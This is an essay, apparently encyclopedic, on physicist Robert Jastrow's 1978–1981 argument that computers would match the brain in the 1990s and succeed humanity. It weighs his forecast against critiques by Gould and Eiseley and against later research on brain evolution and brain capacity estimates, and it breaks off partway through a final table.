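# Robert Jastrow's argument that silicon life would succeed humanity

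## Robert Jastrow and his writing on computers

Robert Jastrow (1925–2008) was an American physicist, the founding director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies in New York, and well known for explaining space science on American television. From 1978 he argued in print that computers were a new form of life that would replace humans as the most intelligent life on Earth. He expected computers to match the human brain in the 1990s. He also thought that machines had replaced biological life in this way long ago on older planets, so a message from space would probably come from something more like a machine than a person. He made his case most fully at the end of *The Enchanted Loom: Mind in the Universe* (1981), a popular book on the evolution of the brain.

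Jastrow had in mind electronic life made of circuits on silicon chips, not imaginary organisms whose cells use silicon where ours use carbon. He did point out, however, that silicon is a chemical relative of carbon.

Jastrow trained as a physicist and spent twenty years in charge of a laboratory that had some very large computers. His argument relies on both biology and computer science, but he was not a biologist or a computer scientist.

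### A physicist at NASA

Jastrow grew up in New York and earned all his degrees at Columbia University. According to Academic Tree's *Robert Jastrow*, he was first interested there in the behaviour of rats, and a psychology professor, Fred Keller, told him to learn calculus for this work. He came to prefer calculus, gave up his pre-medical courses for biophysics and then pure physics, and earned his doctorate at 22.

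At the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, around 1950, Jastrow heard a visitor report that neutrons and protons, which attract each other, sometimes bounced straight back when they met. He suggested that a hard repulsive core lay inside the attractive force, and his calculations with such a core fitted the measurements. Physicists call the result the Jastrow potential, according to Arking's *Robert Jastrow* (2008), an obituary for *Physics Today*. Between 1951 and 1953 Jastrow did some work on nuclear designs at Berkeley and Livermore, but had little contact with computers. In Michael's *An Interview with Robert Jastrow* (1995), he could remember one trip to New York to use a machine, though he was not sure whether it was an IBM or a UNIVAC, and he thought one programmer had been hired.

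In 1956 Jastrow joined Vanguard, the first American satellite project, and studied how the atmosphere affects satellites and where they come down. The Soviet government claimed that Sputnik's rocket casing had landed in Alaska and that the Americans had it. Jastrow went to a meeting in Moscow and used the last radar sightings to show that it had fallen somewhere between Siberia and China. By his own account, in NASA's *Dr. Robert Jastrow, 1925-2008* (2008), this drew the attention of the people planning a space agency. He joined NASA in October 1958, the month it began operating, and became head of its theoretical division.

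The institute was Jastrow's idea. He feared that science would not flourish inside a government centre, and he wanted something closer to Princeton, with visitors from universities all over the world. According to NASA's history of the institute, the agency's administrator approved the plan in December 1960, and Jastrow opened the institute near Columbia in May 1961. He directed it until 1981. Over his career he appeared on more than 100 CBS programmes about space, and often on the *Today* and *Tonight* shows.

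In 1981, the year he published *The Enchanted Loom*, Jastrow retired from NASA and went to Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, where he taught into the 1990s while campaigning on missile defence and climate policy. Encyclopedia.com's *Jastrow, Robert* lists him as an adjunct professor there from 1973. The college's president in 1978 was John Kemeny, a pioneer of computer use whose idea of a partnership between people and machines became part of Jastrow's argument.

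### The computers at his institute

In 1978, *Time* magazine introduced Jastrow as a man who worked with computers daily and whose view of the future was partly shaped by them. James Hansen, who joined the institute Jastrow directed in 1967 and later succeeded him, recalled in Weart's *Interview of James Hansen* (2000) that an IBM 360/95 arrived there in 1968, and that no computer in the world was faster. Hansen used the institute's computers to calculate how light scatters in the clouds of Venus. According to the IT History Society, NASA took two 360/95s in 1968, and its astrophysicists used one of them for mathematical models of the universe.

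Jastrow's own name is on work about the weather. Jastrow and Halem (1973), in *Simulation Studies and the Design of the First GARP Global Experiment*, reviewed computer experiments for the Global Atmospheric Research Program, an international project that planned to observe the weather of the whole planet. The planners had to choose among satellites, balloons and ocean buoys, and some of these existed only as proposals. So the researchers tried them out on an invented atmosphere:

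1. A computer model generated an artificial history of the weather.
2. The researchers took readings from that history, as a satellite or balloon might, and added random errors of the size they expected from the real instrument.
3. They ran the model again and fed in the imperfect readings at the places and times where the instrument would have supplied them.
4. They measured how far the second run had drifted from the first. A small drift meant a useful instrument.

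One result was that temperature readings had to cover roughly 85 per cent of the globe each day to determine winds and pressures. Another was that using a finer model, which takes more computing, could change the answer. Jastrow's group in New York, using a model with two vertical levels, had reached different conclusions about tropical winds from a second laboratory, which used nine. When the New York group repeated the experiment with nine levels, its results were essentially the same as the other laboratory's. Jastrow and Halem warned that a simulated test always makes the instrument look better than it is, because the test leaves out ways in which the real atmosphere differs from the model.

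Milton Halem, the mathematician who wrote that paper with him, had started at New York University in 1955 on an IBM 704, a room-sized vacuum-tube computer that ran about 40,000 instructions a second, according to UMBC's *The parallel evolution of Milt Halem and the third pillar of science* (2024). Twenty years later the institute received the first computer that the Amdahl Corporation delivered, the 470V/6. It ran 3.5 million instructions a second, had up to eight megabytes of memory and cost $3.75 million, according to the Computer History Museum's *Amdahl 470V/6 Computer*. Datapro Research Corporation (1977), in *Amdahl 470 Systems*, rated it at about twice the performance of IBM's competing machine in a third of the space. At work, Jastrow had seen computers become more powerful and more compact, the two trends on which he later based his forecast.

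### *The Enchanted Loom*

Jastrow regarded *The Enchanted Loom* as the third part of a trilogy, according to the Kirkus review. The first part, *Red Giants and White Dwarfs* (1967), was a bestseller about the evolution of stars, planets and life. The second, *Until the Sun Dies*, followed in 1977. *God and the Astronomers* (1978), which shows his religious interests most plainly, is not part of the trilogy. The trilogy moves from popular astronomy to prophecy, and Kirkus's reviewer found that its claims became less well supported along the way.

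The book's title comes from the British physiologist Charles Sherrington. In lectures of 1937–38, published as *Man on His Nature*, Sherrington described how he imagined the brain waking from sleep. Points of light flash across the cortex, which had been almost dark, and trains of sparks run in every direction. The brain becomes "an enchanted loom where millions of flashing shuttles weave a dissolving pattern", and the pattern always means something but never lasts. Sherrington was probably thinking of the Jacquard loom, which wove its designs under the control of punched cards. Computers still took their instructions from punched cards in the 1970s, so the image suits a book about computers as well as brains.

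Jastrow's *The Enchanted Loom* (1981) is mostly about brains. In 183 pages and twelve chapters, it begins with the origin of life and works forward through fishes, reptiles and early mammals to human beings. Jastrow describes the human brain as a building with an old part and a new one. The old part holds the instincts of the reptile and the early mammal, and the cerebral cortex, the seat of reason, has grown over it. From this he predicts that a "still newer and greater brain" will one day join the cortex, as the cortex once joined the older brain beneath it. The last three chapters are "Our Brain's Successor", "The Thinking Computer" and "An End and a Beginning". The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in April 1982, counted fewer than thirty pages on the computer argument.

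### Where he made the argument

By then Jastrow had already made the case twice in magazines. The main texts are these:

- 1978: Jastrow's *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's*, an essay in *Time*. It is the most compact version, and it contains almost every step of the argument, from the growth of computer power to the older planets.
- 1978: an interview with Richard Ballad in *Penthouse*. Long extracts survive in a blog post, Afflictor's *I Say That Computers, As We Call Them, Are A Newly Emerging...* Ballad pressed him on points that the essay passes over quickly, such as why anyone should call a computer alive, what computers would want, and whether people would die out like the dodo.
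- November 1981: *The Enchanted Loom*, from Simon & Schuster. Here Jastrow set the forecast at the end of a long history of the brain and added the idea that a person might move into a machine.

### What computers could do around 1980

Jastrow told the readers of *Time* that the best computers could learn from experience, follow an argument, ask pertinent questions and write pleasing poetry and music. Some, he said, could hold a "somewhat distracted" conversation without the human partner noticing that it was with a machine. His main example was the checkers program of Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM. Samuel had two computers play each other, and they improved quickly once he made them look further ahead whenever they were losing. One of them later beat Samuel and then a champion who had not lost to a human being in eight years. People who built such programs were more reserved about what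 computers could do. Hans Moravec, a young roboticist at Stanford who had high hopes for thinking machines, looked back over thirty years of effort in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978) and wrote that computers were "still much stupider than people in most areas". In another essay of that year, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he estimated that they fell short of the brain by a factor of about a million. Time's *The Mind in the Machine* (1982) lists what computers could do or soon would: read typescript, recognise voices and shapes, mimic speech, plan strategies and translate languages. It also concedes that hundreds of other kinds of thinking were far beyond them. BYTE's *Artificial Intelligence*, from about 1981, reckoned that anyone could buy storage for billions of words off the shelf, and that the difficulty was organising knowledge so that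 a program could use it and new facts did not turn the whole into a jumble. Minsky (1982) observed in *Why People Think Computers Can't* that most of the public believed no computer would ever really think, while agreeing that computers already did things that a person would have to think to do.

### The argument in outline

Put together from the essay, the interview and the book, Jastrow's case runs as follows.

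1. **Life tends towards intelligence, and human beings are not the end of the line.** The higher animals have become steadily more intelligent over the history of life. The human brain, however, has not grown in the past 100,000 years, and a skull of fixed size can hold only so much wiring. If the past is a guide, Jastrow wrote, "mankind is destined to have a still more intelligent successor".

2. **Computers will match the brain in the 1990s.** Their power grows tenfold every seven or eight years, with no natural limit in sight. Each computer generation, meaning a stage of hardware with its own kind of component, packs more circuits into less space: vacuum tubes gave way to transistors, and transistors to integrated circuits. The brain is also a mass of circuits, so a computer with enough of them in a small enough space will reach parity with it.

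3. **Such computers will be alive.** They react to stimuli, reason and learn from experience. They run on electricity as animals run on food, and although they cannot reproduce by themselves, people build new ones for them.

4. **People and computers will live in partnership for a time, and then computers will go further alone.** Jastrow took the first half of this from Kemeny, who foresaw a symbiosis in which each side would depend on the other to survive. People would supply power and spare parts, and computers would manage a society too complicated for people to run. "The partnership will not last very long," Jastrow added in Time. Silicon life would then surpass humanity without a war, much as the mammals came after the dinosaurs. In the book he also imagined mind transfer, now usually called mind uploading, in which a person empties the contents of his mind into a machine and so escapes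 death.

5. **On older planets this has already happened.** Most planets, in his estimate, are billions of years older than the Earth. If life is common, then most of it passed long ago through the stage that human beings are about to enter.

6. **Intelligence in the universe is therefore mostly a matter of silicon.** Life based on carbon is an early phase, and silicon may be "the mature form of intelligent life in the Universe". In 1978 Jastrow expected to hear from some of it within fifteen or twenty years, since television broadcasts from Earth had already passed about fifty stars like the sun.

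## The argument from the history of life

Jastrow's first premise, that life tends towards intelligence and will not stop with us, is an inference in four steps:

1. The higher animals show a trend towards greater intelligence, which Jastrow called "seemingly inexorable" in *The Enchanted Loom*.
2. The past is a guide to the future, so the trend will continue.
3. The human brain, which by his account stopped growing 100,000 years ago, has dropped out of the trend.
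4. Some other being will therefore carry it on, and will surpass us as we surpassed *Homo erectus*, the extinct human species that Jastrow named as our predecessor.

These steps leave open what the successor will be made of. Jastrow wrote in *Time* that only a "carbon-chemistry chauvinist" would take for granted the bigger-headed descendant that most people would picture. In the *Penthouse* interview that Afflictor excerpts, he preferred silicon because it can take a form that almost nothing damages, that need not die, and that can grow into a brain of any size. Animals have kept their brains in shells of bone since the fishes, and Jastrow doubted that advanced beings on older planets still did.

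Jastrow's other prediction, that a newer brain will join the cortex, suggests a different outcome. The reptilian brain remained when the cortex grew over it, so by the same pattern the next brain would work alongside ours rather than replace it. The Kirkus reviewer distrusted the division of the brain into layers and saw it as a return to the nineteenth-century psychology that set a reasoning faculty over the beast within.

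Steps 1 and 3 are hard to reconcile. If the trend were inexorable, the most intelligent animal on Earth should not have stopped advancing for 100,000 years. The two steps are consistent only if the trend belongs to life as a whole and continues in a new group when an old one stops advancing. Jastrow described the history of the primates this way, saying that the monkey's "story was complete" 30 million years ago while the ape went on evolving.

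The anthropologist Loren Eiseley had set out almost the same argument thirty years earlier in order to criticise it. As Eiseley (1950) described it in *Is Man Here To Stay?*, the argument was that evolution moves upward and human beings are the most intelligent form of life, so they will either rule for ever or give rise to a species as far above them as they are above their Ice Age ancestors. Eiseley thought this mistook the recent history of one family for a law of nature. He preferred the "law of the unspecialized", a generalisation by the nineteenth-century naturalist Edward Drinker Cope, which holds that great departures in evolution begin with small, adaptable creatures and seldom with the most advanced ones. The first amphibians came from a slow-swimming fish that lived in foul water, and the first mammals from a minor reptile. If Cope was right, the next advance is unlikely to begin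 with the species that has the most highly developed brain.

Eiseley had also noticed that *Homo sapiens* had hardly changed for a very long time, but he concluded instead that human beings might settle into a stable way of life and keep to it, as ants have for more than 80 million years. He still expected something to replace humans in the end, but he saw no reason to think it would be wiser.

### Gould's objections

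Stephen Jay Gould made his name with the theory of punctuated equilibrium, which he and Niles Eldredge proposed in 1972. It holds that most species change little for most of their existence, and that change comes in short bursts. In his review for The New York Review of Books, Gould was friendly to Jastrow's chapters on computers and accepted that enough circuitry might amount to wit and insight, but he thought the history leading up to them failed badly.

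His main complaint was that Jastrow had revived the chain of being, the old ranking of living things on a single ladder from lowest to highest. Life branches like a bush. Most many-celled creatures are insects, which have prospered without getting any cleverer, and one human gut holds more *E. coli* bacteria than there are people on Earth. Natural selection fits creatures to the places where they live, and a better brain only sometimes helps with that.

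Jastrow could answer that he meant only the path that led to us. Gould anticipated this reply, writing that we care about that path because we stand at the end of it, but that the paths to anchovies and artichokes are just as long. Our path was also full of accidents. If the primates had died out with the dinosaurs, or the dinosaurs had survived, horses might now be measuring progress by how good an animal's legs are.

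Not everyone agreed that the history of life depended so much on accident. In the same year the palaeontologist Dale Russell and the model-maker Ron Séguin presented the "dinosauroid", a large-brained, human-shaped creature that they imagined descending from a small dinosaur. TetZoo's *Humanoid Dinosaurs Revisited Again*, a palaeontologist's critique, rejects the idea, arguing that such dinosaurs would have evolved to look like bustards, big hawks or ground hornbills, because the human shape depends on features we inherited from earlier primates, such as a broad chest and grasping hands. This supports Gould about bodies, but it does not show how intelligent such birdlike animals might become in 60 million years.

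Bacteria were the biggest problem for Jastrow's argument. For about five-sixths of the history of life, some three billion years, bacteria and blue-green algae were the only living things on Earth, and they looked much the same at the end as at the beginning. Jastrow called this a time of "invisible progress". The phrase is partly justified because, as his book explains, a bacterium is a chemical factory that makes several thousand different substances, and fossils preserve little of its chemistry. But better chemistry is not greater intelligence, and three billion years with no trace of rising intelligence cannot count as evidence that intelligence rises steadily.

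Gould also objected to Jastrow's description of the monkey as completed. There are more than a hundred species of monkey, from marmosets to baboons, and they are the most successful primates. There are only about five species of ape, which he called a dying afterthought with one peculiarly capable descendant. The talapoin, a small African monkey, has a larger brain for its body size than any ape. Jastrow could make the ape look like the next step after the monkey only by treating all monkeys as one animal. Gould also listed plain mistakes in Jastrow's account. The first fishes did not have bones in their fins, no good evidence supports the story that Byron and Cromwell had five-pound brains, and the first australopithecines, early relatives of humans, did not have brains twice as large as an ape's relative to body size.

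### Cope's rule

In discussing the dinosaurs, Jastrow wrote that animals in any line of descent tend to get bigger. He reasoned that a big animal is safer from attack, so it survives more often and leaves big offspring, and that this continues until food runs short. Biologists call the tendency Cope's rule, after the same Cope who wrote about unspecialised animals. Gould replied that it is common but far from inevitable. In the most careful study he knew, of clams from the age of the dinosaurs, one lineage in six grew larger and the rest stayed as they were. Biologists had not agreed on a cause either. A group that starts out small has more room to vary upwards in size than downwards, so its biggest members may get bigger by chance.

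Biologists still disagree about Cope's rule. Roy, Brännström and Dieckmann (2024), in *Ecological determinants of Cope's rule and its inverse*, list studies that support it in dinosaurs, marine mammals and early birds, and others that count against it in island lizards, Alaskan horses and insects. Fossil mammals in North America fit the rule well. *Body Size Evolution in Extant Oryzomyini Rodents* cites a finding that descendants were on average 9 per cent larger than their ancestors. Turtles do not fit it, and *Turtle body size evolution is determined by lineage‐specific specializations* concludes that directional change in size is rare among vertebrates, apart from mammals and the flying reptiles called pterosaurs.

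*Cope's Rule in a modular organism* distinguishes three explanations for the trend towards larger bodies. Selection may favour larger individuals, as Jastrow thought. A group may simply have begun small. The third possibility is that small species die out more often, or large ones split into new species more often, even though individuals gain nothing from being larger. Roy and colleagues modelled species that eat one another, compete and evolve, to see when Cope's rule appears. When size alone decided who ate whom and extinction was unlikely, species evolved larger bodies until the community stabilised, much as Jastrow supposed. When extinction was more likely, the largest predators kept dying out and smaller species kept evolving larger bodies and replacing them. When species also competed strongly over their ways of life, lineages repeatedly evolved towards smaller bodies instead.

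Jastrow would need the same kind of reasoning for intelligence, with the advantage to clever individuals producing a steady increase across the whole lineage. But brain tissue uses a great deal of energy. In *The impact of environmental factors on the evolution of brain size*, Michaud, Toussaint and Gilissen (2022) compared 174 living species of carnivore and found a mixed pattern, which they attributed to a trade-off between the benefits and drawbacks of a relatively large brain.

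### From biology to industry

Gould also raised an objection that would hold even if Jastrow were right about every fossil. Evolution requires parents that produce offspring, copying errors that make the offspring vary, and selection among them. "Computers do not breed", Gould wrote. An engineer can redesign a machine from scratch or copy a good idea from a rival's machine, and no mammal can do either. Whatever made mammals' brains grow does not obviously apply to the computer industry. The history of life can predict the future of computers only if the trend has a cause that applies to both, and Jastrow's *Time* essay does not give one.

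Brain growth does have a weaker connection to computers, because only a large-brained animal could have built one. But the past growth of brains is not a basis for forecasting how computers will improve.

### Direction and purpose

Gould wondered why an astronomer should read the fossil record so differently from paleontologists, and he suspected a religious hope. One chapter of the book is titled "A Guiding Hand". In a passage that Gould quotes, Jastrow looks back over several hundred million years, sees life moving from lower forms to higher and always towards greater intelligence, and asks whether a history with such a clear direction can "yet be undirected". This reminded Gould of William Paley, the clergyman who argued that living things, like a watch, must have had a maker. Gould thought Jastrow had read the direction into the fossil record.

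Jastrow called himself an agnostic. Four months after the review, he gave Christianity Today a long interview, *Scientist Caught Between Two Faiths*, and the magazine's editor warned readers in *Editor's Note from August 06, 1982* that he was neither a Christian nor a professed theist. Jastrow said that the question of purpose "cannot come out of science", and that an answer would have to reach him through revelation or insight, which he had not had. He considered evolution abundantly proved but found it "a little hard to believe" that chance had led from simple molecules to man, and he thought an accidental origin would rob man of his dignity. He was drawn to the same question in cosmology, and in 1997 he told the writer Fred Heeren that the beginning of the universe was "a curiously theological result" for science to have reached.

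Jastrow's difficulty with chance rested partly on a mistake, which Gould discussed in a footnote. Jastrow wrote as if Darwin had left only two possibilities, blind chance or a guiding purpose. In Darwin's theory, chance supplies the variations and selection keeps the useful ones. Gould used the old image of monkeys at typewriters to explain the difference. Monkeys that must start afresh after every failure will never produce the *Aeneid*, but they will eventually succeed if they can keep each letter that falls in the right place. The analogy is imperfect because the monkeys have a finished text to match, while evolution has no target, but it does show how selection can build up order without a guide. Jastrow understood this when he explained the size of dinosaurs.

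Even if a religious hope lay behind Jastrow's argument, as Gould suspected, that would not make the argument false, and the suspicion adds nothing to Gould's case about bacteria or clams. But Gould was not alone in suspecting it. Kirkus's reviewer had already noted that Jastrow declared himself an agnostic yet leaned towards seeing purpose in evolution. The oddest evidence is that Jastrow came very close to finding a purpose in the events themselves in his passage about direction, though he later told Christianity Today that nobody can describe the purpose of a series of events by looking within them.

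### A break in history

Gould rejected the historical argument but still thought machine intelligence was possible. He called silicon chips "the agents of our future irrelevance". He thought that if they did produce minds, this would be a real break in the history of the Earth, with no long biological trend leading up to it.

Gould thought that small steps in engineering could still lead to a sudden change in what the machines could do. Water at 50 degrees is not half boiling, and a computer twice as big as another may do more than keep accounts twice as fast, because a system can absorb small additions for a long time and then change its state. He admitted to a personal taste for sharp transitions, which readers of his work on fossils would have recognised. The analogy makes a jump conceivable but doesn't indicate when one would come.

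Jastrow drew on Bruce Mazlish, a historian at MIT, to explain what such a break would mean. Sigmund Freud had said that science had humbled humanity three times: Copernicus moved the Earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin put human beings among the animals, and Freud himself showed that we do not control our own minds. In 1967 Mazlish added computers as a fourth case. After Freud, people could still regard their mental power as unique, but a board of silicon chips might take that away too.

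Mazlish and Gould used "discontinuity" in different senses. Mazlish's fourth discontinuity was the gap that people imagine between themselves and their machines, which he expected to close. Gould meant an upheaval. But he saw a connection, because each blow to human pride had revealed a continuity in nature, first between the Earth and other bodies, then between people and animals, and then between the mind and the matter it evolved from. Machine intelligence might therefore join people and their machines as parts of one nature, even though it broke the physical history of intelligence in two. Gould thought Jastrow had looked for the continuity in the wrong place.

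Mazlish later moved some way towards Jastrow's view. In his 1993 book *The Fourth Discontinuity*, according to Publishers Weekly, he imagined computerised robots becoming a new species in partnership with people, while people grew more mechanical and became something like a new species too, *Homo comboticus*. Kirkus Reviews found the book interesting but finally unconvincing.

### A trend in the largest brains

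Jastrow spoke of the higher animals, so perhaps insects and bacteria don't count against his argument. A defender could claim only that the cleverest animal alive has tended to be cleverer than the cleverest animal of earlier times, which is much easier to believe than that life in general is getting cleverer. But that maximum can rise even if nothing drives life toward greater intelligence.

Gould explained how in his later book *Full House*, using an image that *Complexity, Natural Selection and the Evolution of Life and Humans* describes and argues against. A drunkard staggers at random along a pavement with a wall on one side. He cannot go through the wall, so he can only drift away from it. Life also began near a wall, a minimum level of complexity, because nothing much simpler than a bacterium can live. If each step is equally likely to make a lineage a little more complex or a little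 less, its typical distance from the wall grows with the square root of the number of steps, reaching about 10 steps after 100 and about 100 after 10,000. Across many lineages, the greatest complexity and the average both rise, but the most common position is still beside the wall, where the bacteria are.

Palaeontologists call this a passive trend. In an active or driven trend, something favours movement in one direction. *Approaches to Macroevolution* adds that even without a wall, a passive spread can look like progress if one watches only its leading edge. Distinguishing the two kinds of trend therefore requires checking whether lineages well away from the wall go up more often than down, and what has happened at the small end. On body size, *Endless forms most stupid, icky, and small* challenges readers to name a large group of animals, brachiopods aside, whose smallest members were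 once smaller than they are today. The implication is that the small end has not moved up, as one would expect in a passive trend.

The history of brain size is more complicated than either Jastrow or Gould allowed. *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* (Venditti, Baker and Barton, 2024) used brain and body weights for 1,504 mammals and a family tree to test whether brains had grown more than body size would explain. It found a lasting upward trend in only three orders, the rodents, carnivores and primates. The trend was strongest in the primates, where brains grew on more than 80 per cent of the branches of the tree and bodies on fewer than 65 per cent, and it has lasted over 55 million years. On the branch leading to humans, relative brain size changed at 23 times the background rate for mammals. This pattern does not look like a random walk with equal odds of growth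 and shrinkage. Gould had asked where the progress was, and part of the answer is that it was in the primates, although *Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution* finds that brains also shrank along some primate lineages.

Absolute brain size supports Jastrow's argument less well. Brains heavier than 700 grams have evolved rarely, mainly in humans, elephants and whales, according to *Brain evolution in Proboscidea (Mammalia, Afrotheria) across the Cenozoic*. Whales had large brains about 32 million years ago, while our own ancestors passed 700 grams only about 1.8 million years ago. Whales have had the largest brains on Earth for the past 30 million years. A sperm whale's brain can weigh 9,200 grams, six or seven times as much as a human brain, according to figures in *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*.

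How steadily the human brain grew is still in dispute. The main studies are these:

- Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, studied 285 fossil skulls and allowed for body size. They found that brains grew gradually within each species, and faster in the later ones. This contradicts accounts in which brains grew in bursts with long pauses between them, the pattern that Gould's theory would lead one to expect.
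- Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, worked with 233 fossils and brain volume alone. He found little change until 2 million years ago, growth until 1.5 million years ago, another standstill until about 700,000 years ago, and then growth until about 10,000 years ago.
- Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, describe the growth as "extremely episodic and irregular", and find it in at least three separate lines of the genus *Homo*.

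The studies measure different things, so they conflict less than it seems, and all of them show that later brains were mostly larger. Gingerich's dates bear directly on Jastrow's third step. If Gingerich is right, the brain was still growing well after Jastrow thought it had stopped, and it has shrunk slightly since the last ice age. The standstill before the final spurt lasted some 800,000 years, so a pause of 100,000 years, even if it had happened, would have been no reason to call human evolution "a nearly finished chapter", as Jastrow did in *Time*. His point about the fixed skull does not help his argument either, because the skull had been growing along with the brain.

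A defender of Jastrow can therefore still make the modest claim that the upper limit of animal intelligence has probably risen, and that selection seems to have helped raise it in primates. Why the upper limit of complexity rises in general is unsettled. *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* sets out rival explanations, some of which rely on natural selection while others need only the build-up of random change. There may be no single answer. *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity* tested the drunkard's walk on the backbones of mammals and their ancestors, and rejected both the random walk and a steady long-term push. Occasional shifts from one level of complexity to another fitted the data better.

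None of these patterns supports Jastrow's forecast. A random spread gives no basis for predicting which lineage will go farther. A driven trend lasts only as long as its causes do. Venditti and colleagues mention social life, diet and the use of the eyes to guide the hands among the possible causes of larger brains in primates.

### Whether succession needs the trend

In *Time*, Jastrow wrote that, judging by the history of life, a new species would take about a million years to evolve. Yet he expected computers to match the brain within about fifteen years, a figure he based on his estimate of how fast computer power was growing, not on fossils.

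The argument depends only on human brains changing slowly compared with computers, which nobody disputes. Gingerich's long-term average for the human line works out at about 52 per cent growth in a million years, or roughly 0.004 per cent in a century. A machine that improves tenfold in eight years would outpace brains whether they are slowly growing, slowly shrinking or staying the same. Arthur C. Clarke had already reached a similar conclusion without any law of evolution in *The Mind of the Machine* (Playboy, 1968). He argued that machines would outstrip people because minds can build better minds.

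The trend matters more for Jastrow's claims about other planets, where something that can build a computer must first evolve. A contributor to NASA's conference volume *Life In The Universe* asked whether human beings came from a process that recurs or from one unsystematic chain of events. The accidents Gould describes bear directly on that question.

On Earth that step has already happened. The premise still affects how succession looks, because it presents a risky event in the history of one industry as the next stage of a very old process. In the *Penthouse* interview Jastrow called it "the next stage of perfection". Without the trend, machines might still surpass us, but the history of life would give no reason to expect this or to consider it an improvement, and the case would have to rest on evidence about computers.

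## The forecast that computers would match the brain in the 1990s

Jastrow got his date by extending a growth curve. In *Time*, he wrote that computer power had risen tenfold every eight years since 1946, while in a *Penthouse* interview the same year, excerpted by Afflictor, he said every seven years since 1950. He expected a fifth generation of computers in the 1980s and a sixth in the 1990s, which would "begin to match" the brain in compactness and reasoning power. He was bolder in *Penthouse*, saying the curves of human and computer growth would cross by the end of the century. Machines would then have the mentality of a "freshly minted Ph.D.", powerful at reasoning but narrow and without human wisdom.

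### The arithmetic of the curve

Tenfold growth in computer power every eight years from 1946 and every seven years from 1950 both give a 10,000-fold increase by 1978, when Jastrow was writing. After that, the two projections slowly diverge. The eight-year rate doubles power about every 2.4 years and gives a millionfold increase by 1994, while the seven-year rate doubles it about every 2.1 years and gives the same increase by 1992.

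If P is the power of a computer in 1946, its successor t years later has a power of P × 10^(t/8). Parity comes when this equals the capacity of the brain, B, which gives

t = 8 × log₁₀(B/P).

Because of the logarithm, large mistakes about the brain cause fairly small mistakes about the date. If the estimate of B is too low by a factor of 10, parity comes eight years late. If it is too low by a factor of 1,000, parity comes 24 years late, in 2018 instead of 1994. If it is too low by a factor of a million, parity comes 48 years late, which is still less than a lifetime.

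The growth rate is harder to check because Jastrow gave no unit for it. He spoke of "power" in one magazine and "capabilities" in the other. Speed, at least, seems to have grown more slowly than he claimed, judging by two computers that his colleague Milton Halem used. It rose 88-fold between the IBM 704 of 1955 and the Amdahl machine that reached the institute twenty years later, while the slower of Jastrow's rates would give a 316-fold increase. But the Amdahl was also far more compact, and Jastrow may have counted that as power too.

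The date when computers match the brain depends on what is measured. In a 1977 article, Jastrow noted that the fastest computers did ten million additions a second, while a person needs a second or more for one. Computers had long since overtaken people in arithmetic, but he thought they were still behind in memory and in the connections that let one memory call up another.

### Jastrow's figures for the brain

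In the 1977 article, Jastrow compared the brain with a large computer that his institute had acquired in 1973, then imagined enlarging the computer until its memory was as big as the brain's. The *Time* essay leaves out this comparison.

| | Human brain | Large computer of 1973 | The same computer, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 10 to 100 billion items | a few million items | as much as a brain |
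| Electricity | 25 watts | 100,000 watts | 1 billion watts |
| Volume | one-tenth of a cubic foot | hundreds of cubic feet | most of the Empire State Building |

The enlarged machine would have cost about $10 billion and used half the output of the Grand Coulee Dam. That power use implies an enlargement of about 10,000 times, or four tenfold steps. At Jastrow's two rates, computers starting from 1973 would close that gap between 2001 and 2005, later than he forecast.

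Jastrow's 1990s date relied on a new device, the bubble memory, which stores information as tiny magnetic regions in a thin film. He expected it in computers by about 1981 and believed it was a thousand times more compact than earlier memories. It would shrink the imaginary machine from a skyscraper to a suite of offices. Two more generations at the usual rate would make the machine a hundred times smaller, the size of a desk, by about 1997. His date therefore depended on one device improving compactness a thousandfold in a single generation, although his own rule predicted only a tenfold improvement. If the rule had applied throughout, the desk-sized machine would have arrived between 2008 and 2013.

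His figure for human memory was also doubtful. Ten to a hundred billion is roughly the range people then gave for the number of nerve cells in the brain, so he may have allowed one item of information per cell. But he also wrote that a cell can connect to as many as 100,000 others, and that these connections explain much of the brain's power. If the connections hold the memories, even 1,000 connections per cell would make his figure too low by a factor of 1,000 and delay his desk-sized machine from 1997 to 2021.

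### Later estimates of the brain's capacity

Later writers have disagreed about how much the brain holds. Merkle's *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* compares estimates based on counting the brain's parts with one based on testing what people remember. The mathematician John von Neumann estimated 10²⁰ bits. The psychologist Thomas Landauer found that people retain about two bits a second, whether from pictures, text or music. Over a lifetime that adds up to somewhat more than 10⁹ bits, or a few hundred megabytes. The two figures differ by a factor of a hundred billion, and computers on Jastrow's slower curve would take 88 years to improve by that much. If Landauer was right, shops were already selling enough storage for a lifetime of memories when *The Enchanted Loom* appeared, but that storage had not made any computer intelligent.

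Most estimates based on anatomy count synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100 million megabytes. Researchers at the Salk Institute later measured synapses in a piece of rat brain and found about 26 distinguishable sizes. R&D World reported that this lets each synapse store about 4.7 bits, since 2 to the power 4.7 is about 26. The team put the whole brain's memory at a petabyte or more, ten times the conservative estimates, according to PsyPost's *memory capacity of brain is 10 times more than previously thought* (2016). But 4.7 bits in each of Moravec's 100 trillion synapses would make only about 60 terabytes, a seventeenth of a petabyte. People who agree about what one synapse stores can still differ tenfold about the total, because they count the synapses differently.

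Estimates of the brain's processing speed vary too. Moravec thought that a computer would need 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second, to do what the brain does. Merkle's estimate in *Brain limits* is based on energy use. A nerve impulse travels along an insulated fibre in jumps of about a millimetre, and each jump uses at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, so a brain running on 10 watts can manage at most 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps a second. Kurzweil, in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, used a figure of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. These estimates are for different kinds of operation, but they give some idea of how far Jastrow's curve had to rise. The table starts in 1975 with the institute's Amdahl computer, which ran 3.5 million instructions a second.

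| Estimate | Operations a second | Parity at tenfold in eight years | Parity at tenfold in seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | 2035 | 2027 |
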